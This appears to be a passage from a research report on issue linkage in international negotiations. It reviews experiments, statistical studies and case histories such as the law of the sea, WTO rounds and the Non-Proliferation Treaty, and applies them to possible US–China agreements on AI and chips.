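The damage was greatest under majority rule. Groups that took the issues in sequence and decided by majority vote did significantly worse than groups with any of the other three combinations of agenda and voting rule, and the 1987 working paper reports the same pattern in the points they earned. This is probably because two members can settle each issue against the third without offering anything in return, whereas a member with a veto has to be given something. In an agency where every member has a veto, separate talks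 might therefore do less harm than the overall result suggests.

In an earlier experiment, the same three researchers had predicted that explicit agendas would lower group profits, but the results did not support this prediction either (Thompson, Mannix and Bazerman, 1988, *Group negotiation*). However, groups that needed unanimity combined their members' interests better than groups that voted by majority.

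*The Impact of Consideration of Issues and Motivational Orientation on Group Negotiation* (Weingart, Brett and colleagues, 1993) provides stronger support for joint discussion. It reports two studies of four-person groups, which varied whether the groups discussed issues together or in sequence and whether members had a cooperative or an individualistic outlook. In the first study, with a sample of 84, discussing the issues together improved the agreements and made agreement more likely. In the second, groups that discussed the issues together exchanged more information and understood one another's priorities better, which suggests why joint discussion helped.

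Cooperative groups overcame the limits of negotiating issues one at a time. Their members followed norms of reciprocity, so someone who gave way on one issue could expect concessions from the others on a later one. Two governments that distrust each other can't rely on reciprocity, so discussing the issues together is more useful to them than to allies.

Talks over several issues can also fail more often. Königstein and Villeval (2010), in *Efficiency and Behavioral Considerations in Labor Negotiations*, let participants who played firms choose whether to bargain with a union over one issue or several. Standard theory predicted that they would choose several, but they strongly preferred one. This preference made sense, because unions offered firms a smaller share of the gains in multi-issue talks and more of those talks broke down.

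More information has similarly mixed effects. In *Beyond Dividing the Pie* (2022), Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler found that it raised agreement rates when there was little to gain. When there was a lot to gain, it could backfire, because participants took more risks and disagreed about what was fair. In the talks that succeeded, each side tended to make offers that met the other's latest demand halfway. Discussing issues together may help negotiators find a valuable exchange, but they can still fail to agree on it because they dispute who gets most of the value.

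*Majority and Minority Influence in Group Negotiation* describes an experiment with 97 three-person groups in which two members wanted similar things and the third opposed them. Under unanimity, the third member blocked decisions and harmed the group, but only if that member was self-interested. Under majority rule, the other two joined forces at the third member's expense. A government negotiating over its own security is probably more like the self-interested member.

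Charroin and Vanberg (2024), in *Logrolling affects the relative performance of alternative q-majority rules*, are more favourable to vetoes. If committee members vote for what they want without trading votes, and all have the same prospects, a simple majority gives the best average result. But in their computer simulation, unanimity did better once members could trade votes across enough proposals. This supports giving a broad agenda to an agency whose members have vetoes, although real negotiators, unlike simulated ones, may overlook trades or walk out because they feel insulted.

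### The fixed-pie error

Many negotiators miss trades because they don't expect any to exist. In *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) define the fixed-pie error as the assumption that the other side's interests directly oppose one's own when they do not. In the two-issue example above, A would make this error by assuming that B also values the first issue at 3 points a unit and the second at 1. If that were true, B would lose a point for every point A gained, so no trade would be worth proposing.

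Thompson and Hastie (1990) ran two studies of these beliefs in *Social perception in negotiation* and found that most negotiators began by expecting completely opposed interests. Their companion paper, *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation*, found the same assumption in participants' numerical estimates, rating-scale answers and comments while thinking aloud. Many negotiators corrected this assumption during the talks, mostly within the first few minutes, and those who learned early earned more than those who learned late. This correlation doesn't prove that accurate beliefs caused the better results, since skilled negotiators may be better at both reading the other side and getting good deals. The service-station experiment is better evidence of cause, because the researchers changed how buyers thought about the owner and the number of deals nearly doubled.

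Estimates of how common the problem is depend on what researchers count:

- **Beliefs.** According to Mansbridge and Martin, fixed-pie bias can blind up to 60 per cent of participants to possible gains.
- **Missed agreement on a shared wish.** *Mythical Fixed Pie* (2017) describes an eight-issue simulation in which both sides wanted exactly the same outcome on two issues. In 39 per cent of pairs, they failed to agree on that outcome for at least one of the two.
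- **Missed deals across many experiments.** Thompson and Hrebec (1996), in *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, reviewed 32 experiments statistically. In 20 per cent of cases, the parties failed to conclude deals that would have left both better off.

The second figure measures the mistake of overlooking an issue on which the negotiators have no conflict. This differs from the fixed-pie error, which keeps them from seeing trades between issues on which they do conflict. Thompson and Hastie found that the two errors were unrelated, so correcting one may not correct the other.

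Negotiators could correct both by talking about their priorities, but few do. In one experiment that Mansbridge and Martin cite, only about 20 per cent of participants offered any information about their own interests and 7 per cent asked about the other side's. Some of this silence may be prudent, since a party that reveals how little it minds a concession will get less in return. People also tend to value a concession less when an opponent makes it, as Thompson and Loewenstein note. When a government offers something valuable, the other side may therefore treat the offer as proof that the concession is worth little.

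Participants were just as prone to the error when researchers called the task "problem solving" instead of "bargaining". Outsiders may help more, since *They saw a negotiation* found that neutral observers were more likely than the negotiators to notice compatible interests. Greater involvement made neutral observers more accurate but partisan observers less accurate. Mansbridge and Martin expect politics to strengthen the bias, because politics is competitive and even assigning someone to a side makes the bias worse.

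Negotiators can also be right to believe that their interests are opposed, and this may be true of the United States and China on chips. The mistake would then be to assume that their interests are also opposed on accidents and autonomous weapons, where both countries could lose.

### An experiment on linking trade to a public good

In all these experiments, people exchange concessions. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) instead tested the kind of linkage that Nordhaus proposed for climate policy, in which countries lose the benefits of free trade unless they contribute to a global public good. They placed 600 students from two German universities in groups of five.

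In each round, a player either contributed or kept 5 tokens. Each contribution gave 2 tokens to every member of the group, including the contributor. Contributing therefore left a player 3 tokens worse off than keeping, but if all five contributed, each got 10 tokens, compared with 5 if all kept theirs. Players saw only red and black cards and tables of payoffs, with no mention of trade or public goods.

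In the unlinked game, everyone also received the full gains from trade, worth 12 tokens in one version and 4 in another. In the linked game, contributors traded freely with one another and non-contributors did the same, but trade between the two groups yielded nothing. The table shows a player's payoffs in the version with high gains from trade.

| What the player does | Unlinked, no one else contributes | Unlinked, all others contribute | Linked, no one else contributes | Linked, all others contribute |
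|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributes | 14 | 22 | 2 | 22 |
| Does not contribute | 17 | 25 | 17 | 13 |

Linkage turns a free-rider problem into a coordination problem. Without linkage, a player always earns more by not contributing. With linkage, a player earns more by contributing if at least three of the other four also contribute, or all four when the gains from trade are low, but a lone contributor does very badly.

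The groups played five rounds without linkage and then voted four times on whether to link, playing five more rounds after each vote. Under one rule, a single vote imposed the linked game on everyone. Under the other, linkage needed three votes out of five when gains from trade were high and four when they were low, and those who voted for it had to contribute in the next five rounds. Twenty groups played under each combination.

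| Voting rule and gains from trade | Groups that linked, first vote | Groups that linked, last vote | Contribution rate in linked groups after last vote | Average payoff after last vote, linked / unlinked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote, high | 80% | 80% | 94% | 21.7 / 17.9 |
| Majority with commitment, high | 50% | 95% | 99% | 21.6 / 18.8 |
| One vote, low | 100% | 75% | 72% | 12.4 / 9.9 |
| Majority with commitment, low | 40% | 75% | 100% | 14.0 / 10.2 |

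Before any vote, players contributed 40 to 46 per cent of the time. Groups that linked the issues usually did much better, but they chose whether to link, so some of the difference may reflect how cooperative they already were. The comparison between voting rules is more reliable because the researchers set the rules.

The one-vote rule led groups to link issues quickly, but often with poor results. With low gains from trade, every group linked at the first opportunity, but players contributed only 58 per cent of the time. Their average payoff was 10.8 tokens, below the 11.3 they had earned before linking. Fewer than half of these groups ever coordinated successfully. Across both versions of the one-vote rule, groups failed to coordinate 18 times, and in 15 of those cases they either kept failing or gave up on linkage.

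Groups that needed a majority to link did so more slowly but rarely failed afterwards. The majority rule raised average payoffs when gains from trade were low and made no significant difference when they were high. A majority vote without the duty to contribute did no better than the one-vote rule. The published version, Barrett and Dannenberg's *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements to the Supply of Global Public Goods* (2022), concludes that success requires a majority both to agree and to commit.

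This evidence applies only indirectly to a treaty between two veto players. The players were identical, as in the tie-in models, and under the one-vote rule a single player could force linkage on the rest, which is the opposite of a veto. A treaty that takes effect only when both governments ratify it already gives each some assurance that the other is committed. The experiment is more relevant to adding members later. If an AI agreement denied compute to countries outside it, the founders would do well to delay the penalty until enough countries had bound themselves to join. The experiment also guaranteed free trade to groups that did not link, so it could not test whether a failed attempt at linkage would start a trade war.

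### From students to state delegations

Researchers usually write the payoff tables so that a good exchange exists. Their results therefore measure how often people miss such exchanges, but cannot establish how often governments have one available. The percentages also do not transfer directly to diplomats, who have months to prepare and staff to study the other side.

Governments also negotiate through delegations. *Team negotiation* (Thompson, Peterson and Brodt, 1996) found that joint profit rose when at least one side was a team. Teams exchanged more information and found more trade-offs between issues than individuals did. Meeting privately gave teams no further advantage, and teams of friends reached fewer agreements with such trade-offs than teams of non-friends. These results give some reason to expect delegations to outperform lone students, provided that one delegation handles all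 the issues. The finding about friends also suggests including officials from different ministries who don't already think alike.

Domestic approval is harder to reproduce. In most of these experiments, a deal is final once the participants accept it, but a legislature can reject a treaty or insist on changing half of it. Mansbridge and Martin, however, cite experiments in which participants represented others and were accountable to them. Joint gains were greatest when these representatives also expected to cooperate with the other side again and so had good relations with it. An American president and a Chinese leader are accountable to very different groups, and either may face rivals who would benefit from calling any concession a defeat.

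The biggest difference between the laboratory and real negotiations is the stakes. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, the difference between full cooperation and none over all 25 rounds came to €5 per player. A participant who trusted the wrong people lost a few euros, while a government that reveals its real priorities on military AI, or accepts limits that its rival evades, could permanently lose an advantage. A government may therefore knowingly refuse an exchange that students in an experiment would have good reason to accept.

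## Statistical studies of alliances, trade talks and EU lawmaking

Political scientists have also compared real intergovernmental negotiations that linked several issues with ones that did not, to see which succeeded more often. The main weakness of these comparisons is that governments choose when to link issues, so linked and unlinked talks may differ in other ways too.

### Trade offers in alliance talks

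A list of signed treaties can't show whether linkage helps governments agree, because all the negotiations behind it succeeded. For *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, Poast (2012) therefore collected data on failed European alliance negotiations between 1860 and 1945 and added them to an existing database of alliance treaties. Poast counted a negotiation as linked if a government offered economic cooperation as well as military support, and treated talks among several countries as a single negotiation. Splitting such talks into pairs of countries would count one failed negotiation among five governments as ten failures.

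He then used matching, which compares linked negotiations with unlinked ones that are similar in other recorded ways. An offer of economic cooperation raised the probability of an alliance by 36 percentage points.

That is a large effect, but governments that discuss an alliance usually have a common enemy and already want to cooperate. The United States and China would negotiate as rivals, so the effect may be smaller for them.

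Governments must also keep the treaties they sign. Poast (2013), in *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?*, studied buffer states, which lie between two rivals that are at war or recently were. Buffer states struggle to keep allies committed because they are prone to invasion. If trade provisions made allies more reliable for them, the provisions should also help in easier cases. Poast found that trade provisions did make buffer states' alliances more credible. One possible reason is that an ally that abandoned a buffer state would also lose the trade, as theories of pooled enforcement predict. But allies may also have offered trade mainly to the buffer states they already intended to defend.

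The evidence on sovereign debt is less favourable to pooled enforcement. *Entangling Alliances* (Musgrave 2010) cites research by Michael Tomz that found little evidence that creditors make governments repay by threatening their trade.

### Farm trade and the role of exporters

Farmers in Japan and the European Union have long resisted cheaper imports, and politicians have been reluctant to offend them. Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, tested whether governments opened farm markets further when the same talks also covered industrial goods. In negotiations with the United States from 1970 to 1999, formally linking agricultural and industrial issues encouraged both Japan and the EU to open their farm markets.

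An earlier version of the analysis, *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions* (Davis 2001), divided the talks into 267 cases, each covering one product or group of products. Talks about farm goods alone scored 0 for linkage. Broad agendas whose issues governments could settle separately scored 1, and the Tokyo Round of world trade talks in the 1970s scored 2. The later Uruguay Round, whose parties had to accept or reject everything together, scored the maximum of 3, as did legal complaints that covered both farm and industrial goods. Davis rated each outcome as no, minor or major liberalisation.

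The table shows how much each factor raised the estimated chance of major liberalisation, in percentage points, with the other measured factors held constant.

| Factor | Japan | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest linkage instead of none | 70 | 41 |
| Ruling that the policy broke world trade rules | 66 | No significant effect |
| Strongest American threat instead of none | 38 | No significant effect |

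Threats were much more likely to work in Japan when its ruling party was secure. If the United States made a specific threat, the estimated chance of major liberalisation was 15 per cent when the party held 40 per cent of lower-house seats and 74 per cent when it held 60 per cent. The effect of linkage did not depend on the party's strength. Davis argues that giving in to a threat is politically damaging for a weak government, whereas a package gives it benefits to point to.

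This explanation centres on exporters, who have little reason to campaign for cheaper food imports unless their own access to foreign markets depends on it. In 1991 the head of GATT, the World Trade Organization's predecessor, proposed a draft agreement that tied all sectors together. Japan's export association endorsed it immediately and urged the government to be more flexible on farming. By contrast, when Asian and Pacific governments held broad talks in 1998, each could choose what to liberalise. Japanese business stayed mostly silent, and the government refused even a small concession on fish.

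Linkage can therefore help a government overcome opposition at home as well as abroad. A package that made chip sales depend on AI safety rules could give Nvidia and Chinese AI companies a reason to lobby for those rules. Such lobbying might achieve less in China, where the government has restricted imports of chips that Chinese companies want.

Davis's figures probably overstate how much independent evidence there is. About 47 of the cases come from the Uruguay Round, because each product counts as a separate case. If that round succeeded for another reason, such as new thinking about farm subsidies, dozens of cases would wrongly appear to support linkage. Liberalisation also happened without linkage. Japan agreed to end its beef quota in 1988 after a legal complaint, in talks that the United States never tied to industrial goods.

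### Trades within and between EU laws

EU governments vote against proposed laws much less often than veto models predict. König and Junge explained this by governments trading support across proposals, which Tsebelis's veto player theory leaves out. The EU Council, where the governments vote, gives them two opportunities for such trades. A committee of the member states' ambassadors handles unresolved disputes from many policy areas at about the same time, so governments can trade across areas. Ministers responsible for a single area, such as agriculture, can trade across the proposals within it.

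If these trades produce consensus, governments should agree most often in the policy areas where their positions give them the most to exchange. König and Junge's simulation correctly predicted the most consensus in general affairs and in economic and financial affairs. It wrongly predicted the least consensus in justice and home affairs, but the sample contained only two proposals in that area.

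The European Commission's choice of proposals can explain only part of the consensus. Where the data record both a government's position and the status quo, about two-thirds of positions favoured more European integration, but more than a quarter favoured the status quo.

*Levels of Linkage*, which uses data from the same survey of experts, attributes consensus to trades between the parts of a single proposal and challenges the idea that governments trade across proposals. Governments reached consensus on 58 of the 70 proposals examined, although the rules required it for only 25. They were about 2.5 times as likely to reach consensus on proposals with many opportunities for internal trades as on those with few. The number of other proposals in the same month, policy area or meeting made no clear difference.

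One example is the directive on trade in services, which the Council negotiated from 2004 to 2006. Governments that wanted freer trade accepted a change to the legal principle behind the directive. In return, more protectionist governments let the Commission screen national laws for barriers to trade. A representative of one protectionist state said that accepting the screening clause was necessary to reach agreement.

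*Levels of Linkage* also draws on 146 interviews with representatives of member states. They described trades within a proposal as routine, but when asked about trades between proposals, 77 per cent volunteered that these were rare. Governments often used trades between proposals to block laws, as when Germany helped Britain hold up a directive on temporary workers in 2005 in return for support on another matter.

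Trades between proposals are difficult partly because the Council votes on each one separately, so a government can break its promise once it has what it wanted. An agriculture minister also has little reason to accept a bad farm law so that a colleague can win on transport.

This evidence weakens König and Junge's explanation but does not rule it out. The number of proposals on an agenda is a crude measure of what governments could exchange. Governments that agree on all ten proposals have nothing to trade, but two proposals may be enough for a valuable trade if their priorities differ. The interviewees may also have been unaware of bargains between more senior officials, or unwilling to admit that they had voted against their government's interests. Christina Schneider, whose research *Levels of Linkage* cites, found that poorer EU members supported enlargement in exchange for financial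 benefits, though only in extraordinary circumstances.

Other research on the Council also suggests that governments bargain within proposals. Van Roozendaal, Hosli and Heetman (2011), in *Coalition formation on major policy dimensions*, say that most vote trading happens in the Council's working groups, each of which tries to resolve the disputes within a proposal. Warntjen (2017) explains how governments change a proposal's content to meet the concerns of reluctant members. For example, Slovenia and Malta secured exceptions for very small quantities when the Council negotiated its law on industrial chemicals. Such an exception can win a government's consent without any exchange.

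For AI, these findings favour putting the concessions into a single all-or-nothing text. They also suggest that this may not be enough, because most successful EU packages fell within one ministry's responsibilities, and a bargain over chips, safety and military systems would involve several. In Washington, the Commerce Department controls chip exports, while the Treasury secretary proposed the notification of AI incidents. Each department may resist a deal that requires it to make a concession so that another department can achieve its goal.

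### Why Nixon linked some talks and not others

Musgrave used White House tapes and other records to study how President Richard Nixon chose which issues to link. Nixon wanted Japan to limit its textile exports, partly because Southern textile interests had helped elect him. The United States was also negotiating the return of Okinawa, a Japanese prefecture it had occupied since the Second World War. Around May 1969, after his advisers concluded that Japan would not give way on either issue alone, Nixon decided to link them.

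At a summit that November, Nixon and Japan's prime minister, Eisaku Sato, reached a partly secret agreement. Japan would get Okinawa back, limit its textile exports and let the United States use the island for nuclear weapons under certain conditions. Sato then faced strong opposition at home to the textile limits. Japan did not sign them until 15 October 1971, after Nixon had imposed a surtax on imports and named that date as the last chance for a friendly settlement. The case therefore combines an exchange with a threat, and the exchange alone had not produced the promised limits after nearly two years.

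Textile exports from Taiwan, Hong Kong and South Korea put similar pressure on American manufacturers, but Nixon refused to link them to security. In April 1971 the Treasury secretary, John Connally, who did not know that Nixon was secretly preparing to open relations with mainland China, suggested threatening to withdraw American forces. Another adviser proposed offering Taiwan two or three submarines. Nixon rejected both ideas because bargaining over Taiwan's defence could have endangered the talks with China. Musgrave's evidence mostly concerns Taiwan, so it explains less about Hong Kong and South Korea.

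Nixon's officials also wanted Canada to limit its exports, but they had no suitable issue to link. The United States could not credibly threaten to stop defending its neighbour, and Canada made no concessions.

Musgrave concludes that presidents link issues when it serves their political interests and otherwise keep them separate. Those interests are often domestic. Lee, a political scientist at the London School of Economics, notes that American governments have long used linkage to broaden support at home for freer trade.

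### How these choices bias the evidence

Linkage will look more effective than it is if governments use it mainly in talks that are likely to succeed, and less effective than it is if they use it mainly after simpler talks have failed, as Nixon did with Japan.

Suppose a researcher has records of 200 negotiations, half easy and half hard. Without linkage, 80 per cent of the easy talks and 20 per cent of the hard ones would succeed. The table compares two invented patterns of linkage.

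| | Governments mostly link easy talks | Governments mostly link hard talks |
|---|---|---|
| True effect of linkage | None | +15 points |
| Linked talks | 80 easy, 20 hard | 20 easy, 80 hard |
| Success rate of linked talks | 68% | 47% |
| Success rate of unlinked talks | 32% | 68% |
| Apparent effect of linkage | +36 points | −21 points |

In the first pattern, linkage has no effect, yet it appears to raise the success rate by 36 percentage points, the same as the estimate for European alliances. In the second, linkage raises the success rate but appears to lower it.

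Both patterns are plausible. Governments may work out the details of a trade offer only when an alliance is already within reach, and they don't need linkage when each issue suits both sides. Musgrave gives the example of Britain and Japan, which formed an alliance in 1902 when both had military and economic reasons to cooperate.

Matching would remove this bias if the records showed which talks were hard, because researchers could then compare hard talks with each other. But the reasons for linking issues or keeping them apart may be secret. Nixon's Treasury secretary did not know why Nixon refused to bargain over Taiwan's security, so a researcher relying on public records would probably have missed the reason too.

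Secrecy can also hide the linkage itself. The American ambassador in Tokyo denied that anyone had made a deal linking Okinawa and textiles. Anyone who believed him would have counted two separate agreements as successes without linkage.

Davis's trade data are less exposed to one form of this bias because a trade round covers many products, and negotiators did not decide product by product whether to link. But they did decide how strictly to tie farming to the rest of the round, and they may have accepted a stricter tie when they were already more willing to reform.

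More convincing evidence would come from cases where linkage varied for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the talks. The Council presidency is a rough example, because it rotates automatically among EU members. Davis argues that France, a leading opponent of farm liberalisation, used its turns to keep farm issues with agriculture ministers and away from trade ministers, who had industrial gains to consider. When France presided in both the first and last years of a negotiation, the estimated chance of no liberalisation was 52 percentage points higher. Negotiators could still influence when talks began and ended. France may also have used the presidency to obstruct liberalisation in other ways, so keeping the issues apart may not account for all 52 points.

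## Case histories: the sea, trade and nuclear technology

Detailed histories can show why a particular package passed or stalled, which often can't be seen in statistics on many negotiations. Talks on the law of the sea and on world trade are especially useful because governments first linked many issues and later removed one from the package. The Non-Proliferation Treaty adds more than five decades of argument over whether each side kept its part of the bargain.

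### Coastal zones in exchange for navigation

The United Nations first tried to settle the law of the sea through four separate conventions, produced by a conference in 1958. Canada ratified only the one it liked, on the continental shelf. Beesley (1983), Canada's ambassador to the third UN conference on the subject (1973–1982), says in *The Negotiating Strategy of UNCLOS III* that governments later insisted on a single convention to prevent such choices.

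Countries failed to agree at the 1958 conference, and again at a second one in 1960, on the width of the territorial sea, the coastal strip that a country governs almost like its land. Maritime powers wanted a narrow strip so that their ships and aircraft could move freely, while many coastal countries wanted a wide one to control the fish and oil.

The third conference broke this deadlock by separating control of resources from control of movement, which gave each side most of what it wanted on the issue it cared about more. The convention limits the territorial sea to 12 nautical miles but allows each coastal country an exclusive economic zone of up to 200 miles. The coastal country controls the resources in this zone, while other countries keep their freedom to sail, fly and lay cables there. Ships and aircraft also have a right of transit through international straits, many of which lie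 entirely within coastal countries' 12-mile limits.

The agenda was much wider than this exchange. The major powers had wanted a "manageable package" of issues, but most developing countries, along with Canada and Norway, argued that governments could not settle some issues without settling all of them. They also wanted rules for mining the deep seabed, which the UN General Assembly had declared the common heritage of mankind in 1970.

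According to the United Nations (2014), governments agreed not to vote on matters of substance until a two-thirds majority had decided that all efforts at consensus had failed. No single country had a veto, but a third of them could block a vote. Beesley recalls that the coastal group and the group of landlocked and "geographically disadvantaged" countries used to count their members aloud to remind each other that both had a blocking third and should negotiate.

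Both groups included rich and poor countries, and alliances changed from issue to issue. Singapore was about to join the coastal group when somebody suggested that it belonged in the other. Friedman and Williams found that such cross-cutting interests made the unity of the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, less certain. On seabed mining, however, the bloc held a common position against the main industrial countries, and the talks went less well, as spatial models would predict.

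The wide agenda also slowed the work. In *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea*, Treves calls the package procedure both necessary and lengthy, because each country had to find more advantages than disadvantages in the whole. Governments were nervous about finalizing any part before they had seen the rest, so the drafting committee waited for years and then had to propose more than 6,000 changes in a hurry.

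### The dispute over seabed mining

The draft convention created an International Seabed Authority to license mining and a company, the Enterprise, to mine on the Authority's behalf. It also required private miners to transfer technology to the Enterprise and to developing countries. After Ronald Reagan became US president in 1981, his administration reviewed the draft and demanded changes. Beesley and colleagues from other smaller developed countries sought a compromise until the last day but failed.

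The United States then requested a vote, and the conference adopted the convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. In a statement published by the Reagan Library (1982), Reagan said that the parts on navigation and most other subjects served American interests but that the mining terms were unacceptable. He noted that the countries voting no or abstaining produced more than 60 per cent of the world's output. A minister told the UK Parliament (1982) that Britain took a similar view of the text.

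Under a package deal, such a refusal is supposed to mean losing the other benefits, but the United States kept most of them. In March 1983 Reagan proclaimed a 200-mile zone and accepted the convention's navigation rules as customary law, which binds countries whether or not they join a treaty. It is hard to deny one country passage through a strait that is open to everyone else. The threat of losing navigation rights therefore gave the United States little reason to accept the mining terms.

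In 1990 the UN Secretary-General began informal talks on the mining terms alone. *The 1994 Agreement and the Convention* (Oxman, 1994) compares the American objections with the changes that governments eventually made. The table gives the main ones.

| American objection in 1982 | Change in 1994 |
|---|---|
| No guaranteed seat on the Authority's Council | A seat for the country with the largest economy when the convention took effect |
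| Too little influence over the Council's decisions | Any three members of a four-member chamber can block most decisions, and industrial countries would probably control two chambers |
| Limits on production | Abolished |
| Compulsory transfer of technology | Replaced by a general duty to help others obtain it |
| Amendments without American consent | Abolished |
| Large costs for industrial countries | No duty to finance the Enterprise, and lower fees for miners |

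The General Assembly adopted the new terms in July 1994 by 121 votes to none, with 7 abstentions. Developing countries had conceded nearly everything on the list. According to the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI*, one reason was that commercial mining was no longer expected before the next century. Many governments had also moved towards market economics. In terms of the spatial models, seabed mining had become less salient, so developing countries lost less by conceding.

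A deadline also helped. The convention received its sixtieth ratification in November 1993, so it would take effect a year later even if the industrial countries stayed out. They risked the Authority starting work under the old rules, and developing countries risked having an Authority without most of the states that could fund it or mine the seabed.

The package produced a bargain on coasts and navigation that separate conventions had not, but its mining terms kept most industrial countries out for twelve years. It is uncertain whether countries could have reached that bargain without including mining. Many developing countries had coasts and would have gained from wider zones anyway, so a narrower package might have passed sooner. But they had insisted on the broad agenda and might have refused to hold a conference without it. The failures of 1958 and 1960 are only weak evidence that a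 narrower package would have failed, because dozens of countries became independent in the following years and many of them wanted wider zones.

The talks of 1990 to 1994 covered only mining, but the developing countries were in effect offering better mining terms in return for ratification of the whole convention. Most of the countries that had held out then ratified it. By November 2014 the convention had 166 parties.

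The United States is still not among them, because the Senate has never given its consent. A package can meet almost every objection a president has raised and still not satisfy a legislature with its own veto. The US government has instead begun a licensing process under American law. *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (Marine Technology News, November 2026) reported that a Canadian company expected a decision by mid-December on its application to mine in international waters.

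The Authority has not yet adopted rules for commercial mining, so developing countries have received no share of mining revenue. Mathlouthi (2026) argues in *The plume carries no flag* that the convention's duties to prevent pollution are separable from the mining bargain and bind the United States as customary law. If so, a country that leaves a package may keep some of its obligations as well as some of its benefits.

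### The Uruguay Round's single undertaking

In the Tokyo Round of trade talks in the 1970s, governments could choose which of several side agreements to sign, and many developing countries stayed out. The Uruguay Round, from 1986 to 1994, ended with a stricter arrangement called the single undertaking. Wolfe's *The WTO Single Undertaking as Negotiating Technique and Constitutive Metaphor* describes its two parts: nothing is agreed until everything is agreed, and all members must accept all the results. Governments decided by consensus, so any of them could block a decision by formally objecting.

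Developing countries wanted an end to quotas on their textiles and clothing. Food exporters, rich and poor, wanted lower farm subsidies and tariffs, which the European Community and Japan resisted. The United States and other rich countries wanted new rules on services and on intellectual property, such as patents and copyright. The final package addressed each of these demands. Its farm provisions disappointed many exporters, but they limited subsidies that earlier rounds had barely restricted.

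The World Intellectual Property Organization already existed when intellectual property entered trade talks. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal explain in *The Rational Design of International Institutions* that the countries with the most patents moved the subject there because the new World Trade Organization (WTO) offered better enforcement. A member that wins a WTO case can sometimes retaliate on a different subject. In 2000, for example, the WTO authorised Ecuador to suspend some protection for European intellectual property in a dispute about bananas, although Ecuador never did so. This is an example of the pooled enforcement that bargaining theorists describe, and it gave a small country a threat it would otherwise have lacked.

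The exchange only partly explains why so many governments accepted the result. The United States and the European Community joined the WTO and withdrew from the old trade agreement, GATT 1947, so a country that rejected the package would have lost its guaranteed access to the two largest markets. Like Nixon's bargain with Japan over Okinawa and textiles, the single undertaking combined an exchange with a threat.

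The deal also allowed the two sides to deliver at different speeds. Most developing countries had to apply most of the intellectual property rules by 2000. Importing countries had until 2005 to abolish their textile quotas, and could leave almost half of the trade, by volume, until the last day. Importing countries largely kept to this timetable, but many developing countries concluded that they had made their concessions well before they received the benefit, and some brought this grievance to the next round of trade talks.

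### Why Doha stalled and customs reform passed

WTO members launched the Doha Round in 2001 and again adopted a single undertaking. The agenda included agriculture, industrial tariffs and services. A ministerial meeting in Cancún collapsed in 2003, and the following year governments dropped three contested subjects: investment, competition policy and government procurement. Talks still broke down in July 2008, largely because the United States, India and China disagreed about when developing countries could raise farm tariffs to protect against import surges.

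Wolfe argues that the single undertaking shapes which outcomes are possible but does not cause a particular one. The two rounds support his view, since one succeeded and the other failed under much the same rule.

By the Doha round, a government could block a deal and keep all its rights as a WTO member, whereas refusing the Uruguay package had put its existing market access at risk. The United States and Europe could also pursue trade deals with smaller groups of countries. For many governments, the status quo had become good enough to make a mediocre package unattractive.

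Negotiators also had less to trade. Rich countries had already obtained their intellectual property rules, and some of them, especially the Europeans, had most wanted the subjects that were dropped in 2004. Their exporters therefore had less to gain from a deal that exposed their farmers to competition. Davis's study of farm talks suggests that such linkage works because of exporters' support. India, Brazil and China also had more influence than developing countries had in the 1980s, and the older trading powers could no longer settle most of the terms among themselves. These explanations overlap, and a single round can't establish how much each contributed.

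By December 2009, ministers from rich and poor countries were complaining that they couldn't get the least controversial parts of the trade round until the whole round was finished, according to a news report quoted in *Some Thoughts on "Single Undertakings"* (2009). Some people called for splitting the round into smaller deals.

One of those parts was trade facilitation, which means simpler and faster customs procedures. Governments had agreed in July 2004 to negotiate on it, and they adopted the Trade Facilitation Agreement in Bali in December 2013. The agreement took effect on 22 February 2017, when two-thirds of members had ratified it. The Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's *Agreement on Trade Facilitation* calls it the first multilateral trade agreement the WTO had concluded since its creation in 1995.

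Customs reform could pass without a deal on farm tariffs because most countries benefit from it directly. Faster clearance helps a country's own importers and exporters as well as foreign companies. The main objection was that poorer countries could not afford the reforms, so the agreement lets each developing country set its own timetable for many commitments and delay some until it has received help to carry them out. This is a small exchange of reform for assistance within the agreement, and adding agriculture had only given governments another reason to reject customs reform.

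Even so, the separation was incomplete. Hoekman's *The Bali Trade Facilitation Agreement and Rulemaking in the WTO* describes the agreement as part of a small package of decisions "harvested" from the Doha Round, centred on matters of interest to developing countries. Another decision in the package gave temporary legal protection to public food stockpiles. In July 2014 India blocked the customs agreement to get firmer assurances on food, and it held out until November. It did not oppose faster customs clearance as such, but used its power to block a popular measure as leverage for a concession on a different one. Any member can do this under consensus, whatever the official agenda.

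Supporters of large packages worry that if negotiators settle the easy issues separately, they will have nothing left to trade for concessions on the hard ones. That risk was probably small in 2013, after five years of near-deadlock. It would have been greater early in the round, when a government seeking customs reform might still have offered something on farming in return.

### The unequal parts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

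The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is also based on an exchange. It recognises the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. All other members renounce nuclear weapons and accept inspections of their civilian nuclear material. In return, the treaty affirms their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits members to "the fullest possible exchange" of it. Every member also promises to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

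The United States and the Soviet Union led the negotiations and submitted identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in August 1967. These mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. Mexico and other countries without nuclear weapons pressed for more, and the final treaty has a separate article on disarmament. The General Assembly endorsed the text by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. To take effect, the treaty needed ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other countries. No other government had a veto, and a country that disliked the bargain could stay out, as France and China did until 1992. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

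The nuclear-weapon states gained the most immediate benefit, since other members renounced nuclear weapons when they joined and inspectors could check at least part of that promise. The nuclear-weapon states' own promise to disarm has no deadline, inspections or penalty. The world's stockpile fell from an estimated 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 in the mid-2020s, but most of the reduction followed the end of the Cold War, and none of the five has given up its weapons. Their governments can argue that the treaty requires them only to negotiate, but the International Court of Justice said in a 1996 advisory opinion that they must also bring the negotiations to a conclusion.

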